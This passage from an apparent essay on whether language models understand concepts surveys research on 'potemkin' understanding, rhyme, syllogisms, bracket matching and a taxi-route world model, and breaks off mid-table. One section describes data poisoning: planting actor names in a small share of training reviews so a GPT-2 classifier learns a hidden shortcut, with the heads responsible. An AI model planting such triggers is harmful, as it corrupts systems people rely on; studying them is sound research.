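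Other experiments suggest that models may detect more than their output shows. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues planted concepts in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its default output was a denial that anything had happened, although its internal states carried clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to the planted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 per cent. Its ability to tell nine concepts apart improved from 0.61 to 1.05 bits of information, compared with the roughly 3.2 bits needed to name nine equally common concepts without error.

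*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026) identifies parts of models that could produce such a pattern. The researchers planted a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and had models from three families report where it was, if anywhere. Certain attention heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a change, and others in a later layer help it choose the place. Intervening on the first group could suppress the report even when the second group still carried the location. As with the small models that counted letters, a model can contain information about the right answer that doesn't reach its output.

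None of this work tests whether a model can report how it arrived at an answer, which is what Claude got wrong about 36 + 59. Noticing a foreign state is probably easier for a model than describing the two paths of its own calculation. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, as they did with the journal, so that Claude gives a sum ending in 8, and then asking it to explain its answer. If it still says that it added 6 and 9 to make 15 and carried the 1, the explanation comes from the question and not from what the model did.

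## Defining a rhyme scheme and failing to write one

When researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyming scheme is, it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with one word missing. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", and the third read "Lies a lonely cat, sitting ___". By its own definition, the missing word had to rhyme with "out", as "stout" does. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft", but when the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

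In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) call such a mistake a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They argue that potemkins undermine a common way of testing models, in which developers give them human exams, such as school tests and medical assessments, and treat a high score as a sign of understanding.

### Why a short exam works for people

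No examiner can check whether a pupil would judge every possible haiku correctly, yet a few questions are usually enough. Mancoridis and colleagues explain this as follows:

1. Take all the pieces of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each piece *x* as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct.
2. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Call the set of interpretations that people can have *F*ₕ.
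3. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that expose every human misunderstanding. These are keystone questions. If a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on all of them, then *f* = *f*\*.
4. Models have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. If it includes misunderstandings that people never have, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere.

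They conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. Strictly, it is enough that every misunderstanding a model could have is also one a person could have, because misconceptions that only people have don't make an exam less reliable for models.

The argument is sound, but real answers don't fit it neatly. GPT-4o offered "soft" to complete an ABAB poem, then denied that the lines rhyme. An interpretation *f* gives each text a single label, so no single *f* is consistent with both answers.

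Slips are a bigger difficulty. A tired person can also mislabel a haiku by miscounting its syllables. If every such slip counted as an interpretation, a short exam couldn't rule them all out, and people would have no keystone questions either. If human slips don't count, researchers also need a way to set aside models' slips, which the framework doesn't provide.

### What the seven models got wrong

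The study covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct. They took a correct definition as the keystone and then set three kinds of task:

- Classifying: the model decides whether something is an example of the concept. The material included entries from recent poetry competitions, games written by economics doctoral students, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
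- Generating: the model writes an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- Editing: the model changes or completes a text so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure is on a different scale from the others. Tossing a coin would give the wrong answer to half of the classification questions, so the researchers doubled that rate to make 1 mean chance:

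classification rate = 2 × (share of wrong answers)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models misclassified about 27 per cent of the examples. The other two rates are plain error rates of 40 per cent. (The conference version of the paper prints an overall classification rate of 0.44, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

Averaging the seven models' results within each field, and undoing the doubling, gives these error rates:

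| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory the models were much better at recognising examples than at constructing them, while for psychological biases the reverse was true. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. A game theory prompt could demand a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with exactly four outcomes in which no player can gain without another losing. Someone who understands the idea might still need several attempts on paper to build one. For the Reddit posts, the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the models' errors may match the view of a psychologist who disagreed with the other two. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing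 rate mostly reflects that field.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model with a wrong but stable idea of a concept would still classify its own bad examples as correct. To test for this, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. Each model then classified its own texts in a separate query. For example, a model might write "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme, or near rhyme, and later classify the pair as a non-example. The incoherence score is twice the share of such contradictions, so 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means chance.

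The average score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves in 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent and o3-mini in under 2 per cent. The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, although they examined only output. Contradictions can't account for most of the errors. Qwen2-VL contradicted itself in under 7 per cent of cases, yet it had the highest error rates for classifying (33 per cent) and generating (62 per cent). It may have had stable misconceptions, or it may have failed to meet the extra conditions for other reasons.

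A second procedure extends this self-grading to other subjects. A model first answers a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, each with a correct answer and a slightly incorrect one. The same model then grades those answers, and every unexpected grade counts as a potemkin. On average, 31 per cent of the grades were unexpected, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62.

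Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. The procedure misses any wrong answer that the model accepts, and an unexpected grade means the model made a mistake in either answering or grading. But a single mistake needn't be a misunderstanding. In their illustration, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. Many people who know what a third cousin is would have to work that out slowly, and might get it wrong the second time.

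The two measures also rank the models quite differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had by far the highest incoherence scores, but two of the three lowest rates in the second procedure. If both measured how coherent a model's concepts are, we would expect their rankings to be more similar.

### Whether people can use what they can define

The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but many students can only define it. A student can memorise that an anapest is two unstressed syllables followed by a stressed one and still fail to hear any in a line of verse.

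The researchers did not give their tasks to people. They relied on selected mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make, and some of these are convincing. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third, then proposed 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. It correctly defined a haiku, then filled the gap in a first line that read "___ man" with "Old", which makes two syllables instead of five. These examples show that models make odd mistakes, but not how much more often they make them than people do. Papers often lack this human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, counted 305 without a human baseline and 146 with one.

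In *Effects of orthographic transparency on rhyme judgement*, human participants accepted about 90 per cent of rhyming pairs but rejected only 76 per cent of pairs that didn't rhyme, so they misjudged about one pair in six. *Individual Differences in the Effect of Orthographic/Phonological Conflict* reports that people are slower and less accurate when spelling and sound conflict, and that weaker readers make more of these mistakes. These figures can't be compared directly with the models' scores because the tests differ, but the people in both studies presumably knew what a rhyme was and still made mistakes.

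A correct definition is particularly weak evidence that a language model understands a concept. Many texts define a haiku in nearly the same words, so a model can learn to produce the definition without learning to count syllables, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe carrying the one. *CORE* (2025) reports that when models failed a mathematics exercise, they could usually still recite the definition of the concept it tested. Models that can produce a definition may still fail to recognise a correct one. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can tell when a definition puts a term in the wrong context, but when the context is right they judge definitions unreliably and sometimes reject correct ones.

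Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection about thin keystones. They simulated stricter ones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and checked whether the model then got ten more classifications right. In the conference version, the score rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added questions. The score doubled, though they call the gain modest, and ten correct answers in a row is a hard standard to meet. A model that was right 91 per cent of the time on each question would meet it only 39 per cent of the time (0.91^10). A few examples seem to be a much better test of these models than a definition, though still not a reliable one.

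The format of the questions may explain some of the remaining errors. The triangle question asked for only a single number, which left no room for writing out steps, a method that had helped GPT-4 considerably with ciphers. But the format can't explain all of the errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified somewhat fewer examples than DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, but it was no better at generating examples and worse at editing them. It got 52 per cent of edits wrong, compared with 36 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

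### What a text model knows about sound

Rhyme poses an extra problem for a model that has only processed text. "Night" and "kite" rhyme although their endings look different, while "cough" and "tough" look alike but don't rhyme. Deaf readers face a similar difficulty. In *The contribution of phonological knowledge, memory, and language background to reading comprehension*, they judged the sounds in words less accurately as spelling became less helpful, and did worst when it was misleading. A deaf reader can know exactly what a rhyme is and still have trouble identifying one.

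Language models nevertheless contain a good deal of information about sound. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) compiled 200 rhyming pairs whose endings are spelled differently, such as "night" and "kite", and 200 pairs that don't rhyme. In three Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights, simple probes told the two kinds of pair apart with about 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The probes were generally most accurate well before the last layer, so a model's answers may understate what it has learned about rhyme. Putting slashes between the letters, so that the model received each one separately, raised the best result for one of the Llama models from 81 to 85 per cent, so ordinary tokens seem to obscure some of the information about sound.

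McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, tested whether a model uses this information. They worked with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and trained a probe to identify the sounds in a word from its embedding. The probe was right for about 96 per cent of words, compared with 42 per cent when they trained it on random embeddings. It also gave them a direction for each sound, which they used to change a word's vowel:

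*e* + *c*(*μ* − *ξ*)

Here *e* is the word's embedding, *ξ* is the direction for its own vowel, *μ* is the direction for another vowel, and *c* sets the strength of the change. The researchers asked for words that rhyme with "leet" and gradually replaced its vowel with the one in "let". As *c* increased, the model's suggestions tended to switch from words with the first vowel to words with the second.

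The researchers also found an attention head, about three quarters of the way through the network, that carries information about a word's sound to the point where the model produces its rhyme. When they projected the vowels through this head's output, the vowels fell into an order much like that of the standard phonetic chart, which reflects the anatomy of the mouth. Front vowels were at one end and back vowels at the other, with a few out of place. The model had therefore learned an arrangement of vowels that partly matches the human one from text alone.

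If a model this small represents sounds and uses them to rhyme, GPT-4o very probably did too. Nobody has shown this directly, because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. Difficulty with sound could explain only a small part of the study's results, because only four of the 32 concepts depend on sound (haiku, Shakespearean sonnets, slant rhyme and anapests) and the highest error rates were in game theory.

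### Evidence from newer models

The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat on newer ones, which would probably have much lower error rates. The top models now get nearly everything right in Humanity's First Exam, but it doesn't test definitions, so it can't show whether models have become as good at using concepts as they are at defining them.

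*Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) describes a test in which language models had to find the rhymes in poems in seven languages. Claude did best of the models in four of the languages, but no model matched a specialised program called rhymeTagger in any of them. The models sometimes imposed a common rhyme scheme on a poem with a rarer one. For example, one model treated a ballad as a series of couplets, although only the second and fourth lines of each verse rhyme. This error resembles GPT-4's tendency to turn an improbable coded message into a probable one.

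*LLMs Got Rhythm?* (2026) reports that models, including Claude 4.5, also had trouble identifying types of rhyme in modern Greek. Most scored below 22 per cent on rhymes with the stress on the third syllable from the end. These results partly reflect the use of a less common language and a specialised classification, so they are weak evidence of whether the same models can complete an English quatrain.

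In the poetry results, models that write rhymed verse well had trouble recognising rhymes, whereas GPT-4o failed to produce a rhyme and then recognised the failure. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes an earlier case similar to the poetry results, in which GPT-4 and other models often couldn't answer questions about AI-generated text. Because the ability to produce text doesn't guarantee the ability to analyse it, or vice versa, testing one is a poor substitute for testing both.

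### Absent, idle or overridden

None of these tests shows why GPT-4o answered "soft". The concept may have been absent, with nothing inside the model connecting a memorised definition of ABAB to the sounds of words. It may have been present but unused, if the model could represent which words rhyme with "out" when asked for a rhyme but didn't do so when filling a gap in a poem. Or the concept may have been active but overridden, making words like "stout" more likely while something else raised the likelihood of "soft" even more. "Soft" makes sense after "sitting", and in most accents it has the same vowel as "frost" and "lost", so the rhymes in the other two lines may have made it more likely.

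GPT-4o's later answer that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme is slight evidence against the first possibility. But the answer could have been based on the words' different final letters, and a guess would have been right half the time.

More questions could narrow the possibilities. If GPT-4o reliably found rhymes for unusual words, for instance, it would be hard to argue that it had no grasp of rhyme. Distinguishing an idle concept from an overridden one is harder, because either could produce correct answers to some prompts and wrong answers to others. *BrainBench* (2026) illustrates the problem with questions whose obvious answer is wrong, such as whether to walk to a nearby car wash. Walking usually makes sense for short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. The paper attributes such failures to knowledge the model has but doesn't activate. The wrong answers fit that explanation,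 but they would look the same if the model had activated the knowledge and a stronger habit had outweighed it.

Researchers could investigate this in Llama-3.3, a model with public weights that was one of the seven in the potemkin study. They could collect poems that it completes wrongly and check whether information about the sound of the first line's last word reaches the gap. If that information doesn't reach the gap, the model isn't applying what it knows about rhyme there. If it does, they could look for correct rhymes that gain probability in the middle layers and lose it later, then suppress whatever favours the wrong word and see whether a correct rhyme replaces it. Similar experiments on logical arguments and computer code have found correct procedures that run but are outweighed by other influences on the output.

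## Syllogisms and brackets: a correct procedure overridden

GPT-4o's "soft" would be a case of interference if a correct procedure ran inside the model but less reliable ones outweighed it in the output. Researchers have looked for interference in smaller open models, using logical arguments and brackets in code.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever it is about. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, give two examples of the same valid form:

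- All men are humans. All humans are mortal. Therefore, all men are mortal.
- All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are blond.

The second argument has a false premise and an absurd conclusion, but it is valid, because if all people were blond, all pilots would be too. Someone who judges only validity accepts both arguments.

People often judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion instead of whether it is valid. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which people accepted invalid arguments 90 per cent of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

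Language models make both mistakes. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion like those above, and tested ten open models on them. Qwen3-14B had these accuracies:

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering at once | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
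| Valid | Believable | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid | Believable | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The failure is only partly human-like. The people in the older experiment erred mostly by accepting invalid arguments for conclusions they believed, while Qwen3-14B erred mostly by rejecting valid arguments for false conclusions. One theory of the human bias, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls selective scrutiny, is that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and reason carefully only about unbelievable ones. That doesn't fit Qwen3-14B, which did worst on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

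People, too, may notice the logic and still answer wrongly. *When fast logic meets slow belief* discusses evidence that people have information about validity early on, and notes that there is no simple explanation for why some still answer from belief. Small models still have this problem. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this kind of reasoning, reports a strong effect of believability in a four-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

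### A circuit for completing syllogisms

Kim and colleagues looked for the procedure inside GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 345 million weights. They didn't ask it to judge arguments. It had to complete them, and the first set used letters, so that knowledge of the world couldn't help:

All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The right answer is C, but B is an easy mistake because the text already contains "All A are B". The researchers counted the model as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B, which it did 67 per cent of the time.

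To find the parts responsible, they changed the second B to a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They ran the model on the altered text, restored the original activity of one component at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model back towards C. Together with related experiments, this suggested four stages:

1. Some attention heads look back at the first premise and copy its ending, which favours B.
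2. Other heads register that B occurs in both premises.
3. A head about halfway through the network uses this to lower the score for B.
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the text, where C overtakes B.

When the researchers replaced the output of each of the other heads with its average, these heads alone restored the model's full performance on letters. Removing these heads made performance worse. The same was true when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers or wrote "each A is B".

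Kim and colleagues then tried 90 arguments with true premises and 90 with false ones. Removing the circuit hurt performance on both sets, so the model also used it for ordinary words. But when they averaged out all the other heads, the circuit restored performance only on the arguments with true premises. They suggest that heads carrying world knowledge had contaminated the procedure.

This test doesn't support the interference explanation. If the other heads had been interfering with the right answer, the circuit should have done better without them. It did worse, so some of those heads were probably helping on the arguments with false premises.

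A second test is more persuasive. The subject of the conclusion doesn't affect whether C or B is right, so changing it shouldn't change the model's preference. When the arguments used letters, the average margin between the two answers stayed the same. When they used words, changing the subject lowered the margin by about three times its original size, which reversed the model's preference on average, though the effect varied widely between arguments. So something about the meaning of an irrelevant word was affecting the answer.

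True premises didn't help every model. Llama-3.2-1B completed 81 per cent of arguments correctly when the premises were true and 70 per cent when they were false, but Pythia-1B did worse with true premises (31 per cent) than with false ones (43 per cent).

The circuit also does not seem to track validity. The model has a procedure that works on some arguments, which is much less than a concept of validity. Lowering the score of a repeated term gives the right answer for some valid forms, but it would presumably also complete "All dogs are animals. All dogs are mammals. Therefore, all animals are" with "mammals", which doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms. GPT-2 Medium scored above 60 per cent on four of the 15 they tried, and 4 per cent on the worst. They accept that the mechanism is unlike an expert's use of abstract rules.

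### Separating validity from plausibility

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 arguments and asked eight models, each with one to nine billion weights, to judge them. Probes recovered both validity and plausibility best from internal states about three quarters of the way through the networks.

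The researchers then tried to steer the models away from plausibility. Using 2,400 training arguments, they averaged a model's internal states when it answered correctly, subtracted the average when it answered wrongly, and added a multiple of the difference, *d*, to the state for each new argument:

*h* + *α* *d*

This helped most of the models, but no value of *α* helped Llama 3.2 3B when it was given no worked examples. Negative values generally improved its accuracy on valid arguments, while positive ones improved it on invalid arguments. So the researchers chose the sign separately for each new argument. They found the training arguments with the most similar internal states and set the sign according to whether most of those were valid. Accuracy on 2,400 test arguments rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, and their measure of the effect of content fell from 17.5 to 4.0.

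Llama's states therefore contain more information about validity than its answers reflect. But the researchers supplied the labels for the vote, and the steering then pushes the model towards the vote's result. This makes the result much like an accurate probe, and it doesn't show that a procedure in the model had already produced the right verdict and been overridden. Queloz and Beckmann cite both studies as identifying a circuit that evaluates syllogisms correctly and is then overridden, but neither study establishes this. The vectors also transferred unevenly to another logic test, raising accuracy from 49.6 to 53.6 per cent in one Llama model but lowering it from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent in a Gemma model.

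Bertolazzi and colleagues found a more direct link between the two judgements. They computed one direction that separates a model's "valid" answers from its "invalid" ones, and another that separates "true" from "false" for single statements. The two directions had an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with −0.17 to 0.13 for two control concepts. Adding the truth direction could change a model's verdict on validity, and belief had a stronger effect on models whose two directions were more alike.

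This looks more like entanglement between validity and believability than a contest between two procedures. The steering worked only in late layers, close to the output, so some of the overlap may arise because "valid" and "true" are both words of approval. Either way, believability can change these models' answers about logical form even though their internal states carry information about it. Brackets show more clearly whether a complete and correct procedure is overridden.

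### Closing brackets in code

Programmers must close every bracket they open, so "print(str(str(str(691" needs four closing brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models, with between 124 million and about seven billion weights, lines like this that needed one, two, three or four. Each of these endings is a single token, so a model has to pick the right number in one step. All seven were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but not with more:

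| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues estimated how much each attention head and MLP neuron added to the score of each possible ending, using 350 training prompts for each of four bracket counts. They called a component's mechanism sound if it favoured the right ending at least 70 per cent of the time for more than one count. Few components met this standard. In CodeLlama-7b, 7 of the 1,024 heads did, and one of them was right almost every time for all four counts, making it more accurate than the whole model. Most components did well on one count at best, and many raised the scores of both right and wrong endings.

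An invented example shows how a model can then go wrong. Suppose the correct answer is four brackets. The reliable heads add 3 points to the score for four brackets and 1 to the score for three, while the rest of the model adds 1 point to four and 4 to three. The model writes three brackets, because three scores 5 points and four scores 4. If the output of the reliable heads is doubled, four scores 7 and three scores 6, so the model writes four.

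To try this repair, the researchers multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose using 150 further prompts for each number of brackets. They then tested the models on another 150. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent on both three and four brackets. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100 per cent on everything, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four brackets for reasons the researchers couldn't find.

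The researchers strengthened the same heads on every prompt, and the models remained almost perfect with one and two brackets, so the repair did not just make the models close more brackets. A head that always favoured four brackets would be right on prompts that need four but wrong on the others, so the heads must between them distinguish the four cases. Even at their normal strength, the heads favoured the right endings on prompts that GPT-2 XL got wrong every time.

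However, the test was very narrow. Within each group, the prompts were the same line of code with a different three-digit number, so 150 correct answers were far from independent. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may have made the method look more effective than it is. When they strengthened 20 heads and had three of the models write whole programs, Llama2-7b's score rose from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent, but the other two models' scores hardly changed.

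The repair was also much weaker on arithmetic. Pythia-6.9b's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4 to 34.7 per cent, while Llama3-8b's on addition rose only from 82.3 to 84.3. GPT-2 XL scored zero on addition before and after the repair, so it either had no working procedure for addition or had one that this method couldn't reach. It did have a working procedure for four brackets, although its failures on the two tasks had looked the same in its output.

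The bracket result refutes the argument from failure in this case, because GPT-2 XL scored zero even though something in it could match four brackets. The result doesn't show whether the model has a concept of matching brackets, since nobody tested the procedure on longer or messier code, or checked whether the model could explain it. These studies also don't show that interference causes most failures, since they cover only a few tasks and small, old models. To estimate how common interference is, researchers would need to collect failures across many tasks before knowing which ones they could repair.

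### Actors' names in film reviews

Correct answers can mislead in the opposite way. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They planted one actor's name in some of the positive reviews and another's in some of the negative ones, altering about 0.3 per cent of the 24,862 training reviews. They then tested the classifier on roughly 10,000 reviews, each with its original name and with both planted names:

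| Review | Name that matches the verdict | Original name | Name that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 87.4% | 69.9% | 33.4% |

A few attention heads near the end of the network attended to the name in a review and pushed the classifier's answer towards the label that went with that name. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. Someone who tested the classifier only on reviews with matching names would wrongly conclude that it read reviews very well.

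The classifier could still read reviews to some extent, averaging 77 per cent accuracy with the original names. When the researchers disabled the heads in one trained model, its accuracy with the original names barely changed, but the average drop caused by a contradictory name shrank from 30 points to 6. On negative reviews with the "positive" actor's name, accuracy rose from about 32 to 62 per cent, which means the name had caused many of the earlier mistakes. On negative reviews with the matching name, accuracy fell from about 89 to 75 per cent, because the model had been getting some of its right answers from the name.

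## A taxi-route model and its map of Manhattan

GPT-2 XL could match four brackets internally but still got every such line wrong. Researchers have disagreed about a similar case, whether networks trained on taxi routes learned a street map of Manhattan. Such a map would be a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and relations of a domain. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded from the networks' output that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the most accurate of these networks and found a nearly complete map.

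### A test for a coherent map

In the study's version of Manhattan, 9,846 streets connect 4,580 intersections. Each route is a sequence of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, a list of compass directions such as N, NW and E, and an end marker. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next token without showing them the map. One learned from the shortest paths between pairs of intersections. Another learned from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the city.

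All three networks seemed to do well. Nearly 100 per cent of their next turns were legal, meaning a street led that way. For new pairs of places, the first network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. Simple probes identified the taxi's current intersection in over 90 per cent of cases.

But a network can make legal moves without keeping track of anything. Vafa and colleagues describe a game like Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

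To detect this, one has to look more than one move ahead. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states of a system like this there is some sequence of moves that is possible from one and impossible from the other. The researchers based two tests on it:

- Compression: two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other, so the network should accept the same continuations for both.
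- Distinction: two routes lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the network should accept those continuations only there.

A network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 per cent. Distinction has two scores, both based on the shortest continuations that separate the two situations. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's behaviour that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces. A perfect network would score 1 on every measure.

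| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished between situations almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place differently.

The researchers also forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

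| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

When the detours were random legal turns, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time at the highest rate.

Finally, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could produce such a map, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

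MIT told the public in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". This claim is about the network's internals, but the evidence for it came from the routes the model generated.

### A map that the network uses

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 1.5 billion weights. For each intersection *v*, they averaged the network's internal states when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections:

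*u*ᵥ = (average state at *v*) − (average state overall)

They could identify the taxi's location 99.7 per cent of the time by finding which of these directions best matched a new state. This was a small improvement on the original study's probe, which had reached 99 per cent on the same network. They also tried to change the location represented in the network's state, to test whether the network uses this information.

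They chose two intersections, X and T, each one move from the destination but in different directions. For example, the right move might be east from X and north from T. With the taxi at X, they changed the internal state *h* to

*h* + 1.5*u*_T − 1.5*u*_X

and checked whether the network now made the move that was right for T. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 trials, compared with none when they left the state alone and 8 per cent when they used randomly chosen intersections. With a multiplier of 1 instead of 1.5, the rate was still 76.5 per cent, so the effect doesn't depend on exaggerating the signal.

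To test whether the network's map also includes streets, the researchers inserted the direction for one intersection into an otherwise neutral state, gave the network a move, and looked for the intersection whose direction grew most. It was the correct neighbour for 76.6 per cent of the 8,934 streets tested. Probes trained to predict the neighbour were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training. However, the states also encode where each intersection lies in the city, so a probe might compute some neighbours from location. In two smaller networks trained on random walks, the probes did well but the insertion test mostly failed. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the test suits those networks badly because it supplies only one past position. That may be right, but the evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections.

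The network also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a circle in its internal states that encodes the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi headed roughly that way. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached the destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. The network therefore has separate mechanisms for making legal moves and for heading toward the destination.

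### How the taxi leaves the road

The network's mistakes mostly begin with a weak signal for the taxi's own position. The 4,516 intersection directions lie mostly within about 244 dimensions, so many of them overlap. An intersection's direction is, on average, 48 degrees from its nearest neighbour's. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 500, the overlap alone gives that neighbour a reading of 500 × cos 48°, or about 335, and stray activity must add another 165 before the network confuses the two. If the signal drops to 244, its median strength in one group of failures, the gap shrinks to about 81.

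Mild confusion about the taxi's position usually doesn't lead to an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one. The network also works out the taxi's position largely from its own record of recent positions, which helps it recover. When the signal is weaker still, the network may confuse the taxi's position with an intersection that has quite different streets, and its next turn may be illegal.

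The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This hardly ever happens in training, where routes start a median of nine moves from the destination. The routes used to draw the 2024 map started a median of 32 moves away. On routes like those, these situations made up only 5.4 per cent of the states but accounted for 57.4 per cent of the departures from the map. Repeated detours also lead to these situations, because the turn the network considers least likely usually takes the taxi away from its destination.

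This weakens the argument from the reconstructed map. Vafa and colleagues' comparison placed errors at random, but the network's errors cluster in unusual situations and often follow the streets of a different intersection. A fairer comparison would add errors of that kind to correct routes before drawing the map.

To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the taxi's true intersection after every move:

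| Test | Unaltered | With position added |
|---|---|---|
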